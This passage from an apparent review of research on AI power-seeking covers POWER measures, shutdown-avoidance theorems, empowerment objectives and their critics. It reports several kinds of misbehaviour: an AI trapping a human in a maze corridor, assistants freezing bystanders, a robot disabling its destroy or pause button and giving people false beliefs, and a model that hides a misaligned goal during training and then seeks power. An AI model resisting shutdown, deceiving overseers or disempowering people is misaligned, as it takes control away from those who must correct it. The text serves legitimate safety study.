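4. Total POWER equals c only if no player has a gap in step 1. That means every strategy is already a best response to the others, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

The proof also shows that any excess over c is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to her best response while everyone else kept the same strategy.

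Matching pennies is a simple example of a constant-sum game. Two players each show a coin as heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they don't, so the players' payoffs always sum to c = 0.

| Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at random | Either, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
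| Always heads | Either, at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, player 2 could win every round by always showing tails. She currently breaks even but has a POWER of 1, because POWER measures what she could do. In the third row, both players have the power to win. Stavrianos compares this to a chess game between beginners, where a perfect player on either side would win easily.

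The sum is largest when everyone plays badly, but the players in the third row are no better off as a group than those in the first. Each number is what one player could get if she alone changed her strategy, and the players can't all collect these amounts together. The theorem supports an idea that Stavrianos calls power-scarcity. As competitors improve, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and one player's gain in POWER must come at another's expense.

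The theorem covers fewer cases than this idea suggests. If each player's reward can depend only on her own type and the types are independent, the rewards add up to c for every combination of types only if each player's reward is the same whatever her type. So when players' goals vary, the theorem applies only if the goals vary together, with one player always wanting the opposite of what the other wants. It doesn't apply to an AI system whose goals are merely unrelated to ours.

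Stavrianos expected a spectrum between opposed and shared goals. He suspected that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the total they would have if each player's partners did exactly what that player wanted. This does not hold at every equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 otherwise. Both going left is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, and each player then has a POWER of 1. Each would have 2 with a fully cooperative partner, so players with the same goals can lack power because they have settled on a poor convention.

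### A human and a faster AI

One-shot games have no sequence of states, so they can't show which positions in an environment give an agent power. Harris, whose single-agent maps of mazes appeared earlier, proposed a definition for two agents that move through an environment together. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The definition avoids the problem of multiple equilibria by fixing the order in which the two agents learn:

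1. Draw a reward function for each agent from a joint distribution, which determines how closely their goals are related.
2. Let the human learn an optimal policy while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of nature.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn its own optimal policy against it.
4. Let both policies run, and record the value of every joint state for each agent.
5. Subtract the current reward, rescale and average over many draws, as for ordinary POWER.

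The order of learning reflects an assumption that advanced AI will learn so fast that people will seem to stand still by comparison. Each agent faces a fixed environment while it learns, so there is no equilibrium to choose.

The result for the AI is a maximum over its policies, like ordinary POWER, but the result for the human is not, because she prepared for an AI that moved at random. In matching pennies, suppose the AI at first shows heads slightly more often than tails. A human who wins by matching learns to show heads every time, and the AI then learns to show tails every time. By this definition the human has −1 and the AI has 1. By the definition for Bayesian games both have 1, since the human would win if she alone could now change her policy. Harris's definition is much more pessimistic because it measures what people get once they can no longer adapt.

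The first experiments used a 3×3 grid. The agents could pass through each other and occupy the same cell, so there were 81 joint states. Each agent's reward for each joint state was an independent draw between 0 and 1.

When both agents had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. The human's POWER was slightly higher when the AI was in the centre and she was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). In effect, she was better off giving the central position to an ally that could take her actions into account when planning.

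With independent reward functions, the human's POWER was highest when she was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on hers. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default.

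He then mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, so that β is also the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between the two agents' POWER rose to zero at a β of about 0.2. In this environment, the human and the AI therefore tended to favour opposite positions unless their goals were somewhat aligned.

### Mazes and blocked corridors

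In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. They also barred the agents from occupying the same cell, so that one can block the other. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| | Agents can overlap (961 states) | Agents cannot overlap (930 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
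| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents. Under it, two adjacent agents each have one fewer move, so both have less POWER. One comparison kept the human in the same position and placed the AI either in the corridor cell next to her or at a junction further away. Without the rule, her POWER was 0.680 with the AI beside her and 0.653 with the AI at the junction. With the rule, her POWER was lower with the AI beside her (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651).

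For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, where an AI near the entrance can trap the human. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it could do this, and the human's was low there. When the researchers raised γ step by step, the effect appeared rather abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them.

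### Where the conflict comes from

The correlation is about −0.5 in the grid and −0.54 in the maze, even though the agents can walk through each other and have no obvious reason to be in conflict. According to a footnote, this is because each joint state has its own reward, so every move by the AI gives the human a completely new set of rewards for the cells around her.

One can calculate the effect for agents that care only about the next step. While the human learns, the AI moves at random, so she has to judge each cell by her average reward over all the places the AI might go. The more places there are, the closer these averages are to 0.5, and the less she gains by picking the best cell. If she has four moves, her POWER is about 0.67 when the AI has three moves and about 0.65 when it has four, close to the 0.680 and 0.653 measured in the maze at γ = 0.1. The AI knows where she will go,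 so it takes the best of its own moves, which is why her position hardly affects its POWER.

In the version with overlap, if the human's rewards depended only on her own cell and the AI's only on its own, neither agent could affect the other, and the correlation over all 81 states of the grid would be exactly zero. "Misalignment by default" therefore arises in these cases because each agent's goals depend on where the other agent is, in a way that changes arbitrarily with every step the other takes. People do care about some things that other agents change, but not in this arbitrary way.

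The case of the trapped human is better evidence. Blocking a corridor limits where she can go, whatever her rewards are. This is a familiar form of power over someone, and the measure detected it without anyone labelling those states as dangerous.

The design has other limits. The AI dominates by definition, and Harris did not model two roughly equal agents that adapt to each other. The AI's random behaviour in step 2 also affects the results. In early tests, giving it a fixed routine instead mostly made the human easier to exploit later. A correlation does not measure magnitudes, so −0.5 could describe a human who loses almost everything or almost nothing. Finally, the researchers ran hundreds of experiments but described only a handful in detail, and they call their conclusions "grounded in anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation".

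### Penalising one agent's power over another

These definitions describe a situation, but other researchers want a quantity that a designer can build into an agent's objective. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, consider teams of AI agents that share a task. A team trained only on its task may come to depend on every member doing its part, so that one faulty or hostile agent can ruin the result.

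Their measure is closer to Dahl's "power over" than to the ability to achieve many goals. The power that agent j has over agent i in a state is the difference between two expected returns for i:

- what i gets if everyone follows their current policies
- what i gets if j takes the worst possible action for i at this step and everyone then goes back to their policies

Power here depends on how the actions open to j differ in their effects on i. If every one of those actions takes ten points from i, j has no power over i, because j could not have prevented the loss.

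Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. In one example game, a trusting action gives a player a reward of 3, or 0 if the other player attacks, while a guarded action always gives 2. If the other player cooperates, the trusting action is worth 3 − 3λ, so an agent with λ above 1/3 chooses the guarded action, giving up one point of reward for safety.

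The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, an agent that saw a teammate fail would stop guarding against failure afterwards, which is the opposite of what a designer wants. Li and Dennis prove that a set of policies always exists in which every agent makes the best trade-off given the others' policies. Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because the penalty depends on the policies themselves, so they build a second game in which a teammate turns hostile for one step with probability λ.

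That construction suggests training agents by replacing a teammate's action with a hostile one with probability λ. The alternative, calculating the power penalty at every step and subtracting it from the reward, requires a simulator that can go back and try the hostile action.

They tested both methods in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two agents can each use a distant private pot or a shared one nearby. The agents make the most soups, nine, when one of them uses the shared pot, but the other can spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. With λ = 0.25, the averages over five runs were:

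| Training method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

Giving up a tenth of the reward reduced power by more than half over most of the table. In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points, and λ was 0.0001. Agents trained with the penalty at every step cut power from six figures to about 135 and again lost a tenth of their task reward. Occasional hostile actions did not reliably help, because at that λ they occurred only once in 10,000 steps.

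The measure considers only a single hostile step. By this definition, an agent has no power if it needs two consecutive steps to do any damage and its ordinary policy undoes the first. The measure also assumes that the designer knows agent i's reward function. This is reasonable for a team of cooks with a common score, but people's goals are not fixed or written down.

### Human power as an objective

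Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply the idea of many possible goals to people. They propose an AI system that has no task of its own and acts to increase human power, without trying to guess people's actual goals.

A goal is an event that a person might want to bring about, such as reaching a particular place. For each goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if she had that goal. The estimate allows for her mistakes, habits and expectations about other people, so it is closer to suboptimal POWER than to POWER. Her power in bits is

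W = log₂(V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …)

Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is normally 2, which rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that each have a probability of 1/2 if their coin is chosen, is worth log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. For the two buttons that light the wrong lamp one time in ten, the formula gives log₂(2 × 0.81), or 0.70 bits.

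The robot's reward combines the power of everyone it affects:

U = −(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)^η

With ξ = 1, a person with no choice adds 1 to the sum in brackets, one with 1 bit of power adds 1/2, and one with 2 bits adds 1/4. The robot aims to keep this sum small, so it gains most by helping the people with the least power. Setting η above 1 also discourages it from trading people's power at one time for power at another.

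Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, so each contributes 1/2 and the sum is 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, her contribution rises to 1. The other person's contribution is always positive, so the sum stays above 1, which is worse than before, however much power he gains.

With more people, this protection weakens. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's choice and giving the other two 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, so the robot would do this. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, state the general condition that one person's loss of their 1 bit cannot be outweighed by the gains of k others who also start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person against the combined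 gains of a million others.

The 2026 paper also derives most of the formulas from axioms. For example, a person's power should rise if she gets slightly better at a goal she can already achieve fairly reliably and worse by the same amount at a goal she is less able to achieve. This requires ζ to be above 1. Her power across two unrelated situations should be the sum of her power in each, which leads to the logarithm. The axioms don't determine the exact values of ζ and ξ, and they can't determine how much one person's freedom should count against another's.

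Like Harris, Heitzig and Potham avoid choosing an equilibrium by working out human behaviour before the robot's policy. Their humans don't expect the robot to act at random, though. Each person assumes that it will take the worst action that its commitments still allow. The robot can therefore increase people's power by binding itself, for instance by promising to respond to a command in a certain way. (In environments where states can repeat, the equations may still have more than one solution.)

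If people choose less accurately from longer lists, the formulas imply that the robot should offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably they choose. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is six. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. The robot also asks for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and a person whose discount rate is 0.99, asking once before obeying raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

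In the only simulation, a robot and a human shared a small grid with a locked door. The robot knew only that the human might want to reach any open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is a proof of concept, but it didn't test how the robot would divide power among people because there was only one human.

Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It may disable the pause button as well if it expects people to use it often or considers its help very valuable. So a robot that overestimates its usefulness could refuse to be switched off on the grounds that staying on protects human power.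 The robot may also give people false beliefs about each other if that helps them coordinate.

Counting goals also brings back the problem of the prisoner with the toy combination lock. The prisoner would seem to need little protection unless the designer leaves the lock's settings out of the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

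### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants will serve a particular user rather than everyone nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant is trained to help someone else. They measured effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about her later position. They call a bystander disempowered if her empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

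Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small gridworlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to their goals by the shortest route, and new goals appear when they arrive. The researchers generated 400 layouts of 5×5 cells, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

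| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective includes the bystander, but the assistants harmed her in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards her goal and then stood on it. Some built a narrow passage and stayed in it. An assistant that could freeze her did so whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats her movements as noise. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment assumes, when calculating it, that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant has less reason to stop her.

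The contrast between 96% and 27% in the same layouts shows that the assistant's objective matters a great deal. Apart from the 96%, the percentages are harder to interpret because the paper counts any decrease, however small, as disempowerment. If the assistant had no real effect, random measurement error alone would produce a rate of about 50%, so most of the table doesn't show that assistants generally make bystanders worse off. Rates of 27% and 31% suggest that assistants often left the bystander with at least as much control as before.

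The results also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free her by accident, so leaving her trapped counts as disempowerment. The power estimates also assume that all agents move at random over the next three steps, so they measure how the assistant has rearranged the grid but mostly don't measure how it would respond to the bystander's next moves.

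In 110 further layouts, Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

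A plain sum would let the assistant take the bystander's last bit if the user gained slightly more than one bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out that exchange between two people, but it would probably disadvantage the user further. Both objectives require the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, which is much easier in a 25-cell grid than in an office or a street.

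## Whether agents tend to seek power in this sense

A state's POWER measures how useful the state would be for many goals, but an agent chooses actions to achieve its own goal. Turner and colleagues therefore separate two properties of an action. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. An action's optimality probability is the chance that at least one optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward function takes it.

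In the eight-state environment, with uniform IID rewards and γ close to 1, the agent's three possible first moves compare as follows:

| First move | POWER of the next state | Optimality probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right junction | 0.667 | 0.471 |
| Left junction | 0.583 | 0.294 |
| Terminal state | 0.500 | 0.235 |

Both columns rank the moves in the same order. But going straight to the terminal state is the best plan for almost a quarter of these reward functions.

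### A detour through a more powerful state

The definition of POWER does not imply that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix with a small counterexample, and the following layout reproduces their numbers. An agent can go north to a camp or north-east to a crossroads. At the camp it can stay forever or move on to the crossroads. From the crossroads it must continue to one of two end states.

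At γ = 1, an agent at the camp has three places where it could settle, so with uniform IID rewards its POWER is 3/4. At the crossroads it has only two, and its POWER is 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER. But north is optimal only if the camp has the highest reward of the three places, so its optimality probability is 1/3. Otherwise one of the end states is best, and the north-east route reaches it a step sooner, so north-east has an optimality probability of 2/3.

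The two measures disagree because POWER is an average, while optimality probability only counts how many goals favour each action. At γ = 0.99, an agent that prefers the camp gains on average about 25 units of reward by going north. An agent that prefers an end state loses only about 0.4 by taking the detour. The few large gains outweigh the many small losses in the average, but the count gives every goal equal weight.

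### When more options make an action optimal

Proposition 6.9 in the same paper gives conditions under which an action with more options tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal, at any discount rate. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after action a′ into one available after action a. Then:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.
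- If the agent can get to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions now, action a is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward distributions.

"Most" again refers to a count within each orbit, with ties allowed.

In the eight-state environment, swapping the two sides turns every plan that starts by going left into one that starts by going right. There are 28 reward functions that give 1 to two states and 0 to the rest. At γ = 0.9, ten of these favour going right, eight favour going left, and ten favour neither.

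The camp does not meet the copying condition. A detour through it reaches the end states one step later than the direct route, so no relabelling turns the direct plans into plans that go north. The proposition therefore does not apply to going north, even though the delay is only one step.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

Few real environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues obtain more general results for agents that maximise their long-run average reward (γ = 1), which depends only on how often they visit each state in the long run.

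Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such long-run patterns. If swapping pairs of states turns one set into part of the other, and neither set shares a state with any remaining undominated pattern, then for most reward distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. The second condition ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of those remaining patterns.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent could stay forever. Suppose the agent could also stay forever in another state, y. If staying in x is the only optimal outcome for a reward function, swapping the rewards of x and y gives a reward function for which staying in y is better. Each reward function that favours x therefore has its own partner that doesn't, so those that favour x can't be in the majority. If there is a third state in which the agent could stay, the reward functions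 that favour x are in the minority in at least some orbits.

The claim that optimal policies for average reward tend to avoid shutdown follows if x is a terminal state that represents being switched off. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up anywhere else. By contrast, a robot that tends not to stay forever in the middle of a room may still walk through the middle.

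The theorem describes where agents tend to end up, and it predicts an action only at a fork, where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns. In the layout with the camp, most agents end up in one of the two end states, but both first moves lead there, so the theorem doesn't predict which move they make first. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

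Results for γ = 1 also do not automatically apply to agents that discount the future slightly. They carry over for POWER because it is continuous in γ, but Turner and colleagues had no matching result for optimality probability and left it to future work.

They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able to. They also conjecture that optimal policies for γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but add that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner (2022) goes further in the abstract of his dissertation, inferring that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This inference requires the goals of actual agents to resemble a random draw, which none of the theorems establishes.

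### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad examines what the theorems contribute to the wider argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power. He uses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
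4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. Such a loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the third and fourth premises. If almost any goal makes power useful, safe goals are hard to find and unsafe agents will seek power. Thorstad replies that this argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue certain instrumental values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those values at all. For example, most people pursue money, but almost nobody tries to rule the world.

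Thorstad thinks the theorems' conclusion about shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument, where it answers the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower them. It doesn't show that a system would try to disempower anyone. The definition of POWER doesn't show this either, because an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales also benefits from being in a better position to do so.

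The best reply is that resisting shutdown can be harmful even if the agent does not intend to harm anyone. If an agent has an ordinary fault and prevents people from correcting it, it has taken away part of their control. In Harris's maze simulations, an AI agent also gained POWER by trapping a human agent in a corridor, although their goals were independent. These are reasons to take the fourth premise seriously, but both cases fall well short of total disempowerment. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive when an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power, so a defender of the argument also has to show that such chances will arise.

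### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the counting argument can also support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left or right room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

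With γ close to 1 and uniform IID rewards, the single terminal state is the best destination for 24% of reward functions. Replacing it with a Dreamland of ten states raises this to 76%.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers can easily make them safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states as practically the same, then the number of states on each side of a choice, which the argument about shutdown relies on, doesn't predict behaviour.

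A defender should accept the second half of the dilemma and change what counts as an option. As with splitting one end state into ten, extra states increase POWER only if the agent's possible goals distinguish between them. If the goals depend on a few features, such as which tasks get done, one can reassign rewards among those features instead of among individual states. All of Dreamland may then count as one option, like shutdown, while different outcomes in the outside world still count separately. This restores the prediction that most goals favour staying active, but the prediction then depends on an assumption about which features goals can involve, not only on the structure of the environment.

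The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company that wants its agents to work has a reason to train them not to leave for Dreamland. And an agent that wanted to count sheep forever would need a computer that kept running, so it might not be harmless outside the model.

### Goals an agent could have had

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on reassignments of them. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3 per step, the two inner states on the left 2 each, and those on the right 1 each. It prefers to be shut down, even though many reassignments of these numbers would make it prefer something else.

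The theorem is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals. Thorstad compares this to a person choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out otherwise. If blackmail and murder are also options, three quarters of the ways to assign four different values to the four acts put a crime on top, but that doesn't make a decent upbringing any more likely to produce a criminal.

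The original theorem offers no general answer to this, because it contains no model of how an agent acquires its goals.

Turner and colleagues respond that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may struggle to specify a harmless member of the orbit. A fuller reply needs an account of training, which later work tries to provide.

### Random desires without a Markov decision process

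In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead her to do. Her desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, not to each state along the way.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. One could reply that gathering resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't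 want, so the reply depends on an assumption about Sia's desires.

He counts an act as convergent in a weak sense if Sia has a greater than 1/n chance of choosing it from n acts. He finds three biases toward acts of this kind.

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. With independent uniform utilities, the coin toss is best 29% of the time and each certain act 35%, because the average of two draws is rarely very high.
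- **Preserving her desires.** This agrees with one item on Bostrom's list. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-authored, disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.
- **Having more choices later.** If one act leads to a fixed outcome and another leads to a later choice between two outcomes, the second is best two times in three.

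The bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can either stay safely where she is, which has one possible outcome, or set out and then choose among five missions that all end in her destruction. If the utilities of the outcomes are independent, she sets out five times in six. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer people to interact with.

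The best reply is that independent desires over complete histories are a poor model of the goals AI systems will have. Goals such as making money or finishing tasks depend on features that many histories share, and resources often help with many such goals at once. This assumption about likely goals is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it accepts Gallow's main point that the danger doesn't follow from rationality and ignorance of an agent's desires alone.

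### Decision procedures that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still applies to them as long as they are retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 respectively, an agent that maximises utility chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The same two swaps turn any utility function that favours death into two variants that favour survival.

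The general theorem covers any procedure that takes a parameter and returns the probability of choosing from set A or set B. Suppose that n reassignments each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and that the new parameters are all distinct and among those under consideration. Then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues had asked whether many symmetries imply a stronger tendency than one, and under these conditions they do.

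| Rule for choosing an outcome in Pac-Man | Result across parameter settings | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the outcome with the highest utility | Survival for 4 of the 6 arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 | Yes |
| Choose one of the three outcomes at random | Two-thirds chance of survival at every setting | Yes, trivially |
| Die at setting 1, survive at settings 2 to 6 | Survival at 5 of 6 settings | Yes |
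| Always die | Never survival | No |

The theorem's breadth is also a weakness. Even a rule that picks outcomes at random "tends to seek power" by this standard, although it does nothing like wanting or planning. The theorem shows which outcomes are common across settings, but it takes a separate argument to show that an agent pursues them.

Whether agents tend to seek power also depends on whether rewards are assigned to actions or to outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, one of the other four actions is best four times as often as going down when rewards are reassigned. But if the reward depends on where the player ends up, and the player will die unless it goes down, most reward functions make going down the best choice because it keeps more outcomes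 available.

Turner and Tadepalli connect retargetability with competence. They consider rewards based on the keys, swords, torches and amulets a player holds at the end of the game, so changing the reward means changing four item values rather than a separate reward for every screen. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of item values can redirect it to another. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from elsewhere if swords become more valuable than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power in the real world.

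This replaces the assumption of optimality with an assumption about which parameters designers might choose. If their choices favour a few safe settings, the majority within an orbit doesn't describe the agents they build. Turner and Tadepalli also say the result gives no cause for concern when agents are aligned or not retargetable.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply most directly to Thorstad's point about reassigned goals. They consider only goals in the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that function.

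In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It competently pursued an unintended goal, although the feedback it had received was correct.

Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can accept shutdown or do something else. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't get back to any state it saw in training. The rewards in the states it can still reach therefore had no effect on its training, so reassigning them always yields another training-compatible goal.

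The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. In the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown gives 5, and staying in a neighbouring state gives 0.3 per step. Staying is worth 3 from the moment the agent arrives, so the agent prefers shutdown. After the swap, staying is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 0.3, so the agent stays active.

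The swap works whenever the agent's expected discounted number of visits to the other state exceeds 1. If the agent can stay in a state d steps away, that number is γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, every such state within 22 steps qualifies, while at γ = 0.5 only those one step away do. With n qualifying states, each goal that favours shutdown has n distinct partners that favour avoiding it. So among goals that favour either shutdown or avoiding it, at least n/(n+1) favour avoiding it, which is 90% for nine states.

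The result needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar state openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a uniformly random member of the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high enough.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new situation.

The ban on negative rewards matters because many designers give an agent a small negative reward at every step. If every available state gives −1 per step and shutdown gives −1 only once, shutdown is the best option. Giving a positive shutdown reward only once also makes shutdown less attractive in the comparison. Suppose shutdown instead gave 5 on every later step, as Turner and colleagues' terminal state could, and the only alternative was a state ten steps away that gave 3. At γ = 0.9, the agent would prefer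 shutdown both before and after the two rewards were swapped. This effect of distance disappears for a very far-sighted agent.

The uniform draw is the most doubtful assumption. The CoinRun agent learned a simple goal, to go to the end of the level, and applied it in a new place, rather than learning an arbitrary reward for each unfamiliar state. If learned goals generally carry over this way, a goal that continues a pattern from training is much more likely than one with scrambled rewards in new states. Krakovna and Kramar show that goals that oppose shutdown can be compatible with training, but trained agents may not learn such goals.

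Thorstad accepts that misspecified rewards and unintended goals occur in language models, but thinks that broad training narrows the ways their goals go wrong. He says the argument for catastrophe needs a severe kind of misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to human disempowerment or valuing something else enough to outweigh it. As evidence of moral understanding, he reports that GPT-4o refused a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a moral reason when asked, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when the harmful option was less obvious.

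*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to worry about power-seeking that doesn't depend on how many goals favour it. Suppose a capable system already has a misaligned goal with a broad scope and knows that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour. It then behaves well during training and earns high reward, which reinforces the goal behind its behaviour. Once it detects that training is over, it can seek power more openly. This would explain how such a goal could survive training, but it assumes that the goal has already arisen.

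### Reward is not the agent's goal

The original theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner has since argued that this is a mistake for most reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that the reward changes a network's parameters and so affects how it behaves outside its training situations, but this doesn't ensure that the trained agent will try to obtain reward there.

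Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever in the robot's neural network led it to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may come to pursue tidiness and not care about the button. An optimal policy for the button signal might seize the button, but that doesn't show that training with the signal produces a robot that wants to seize it.

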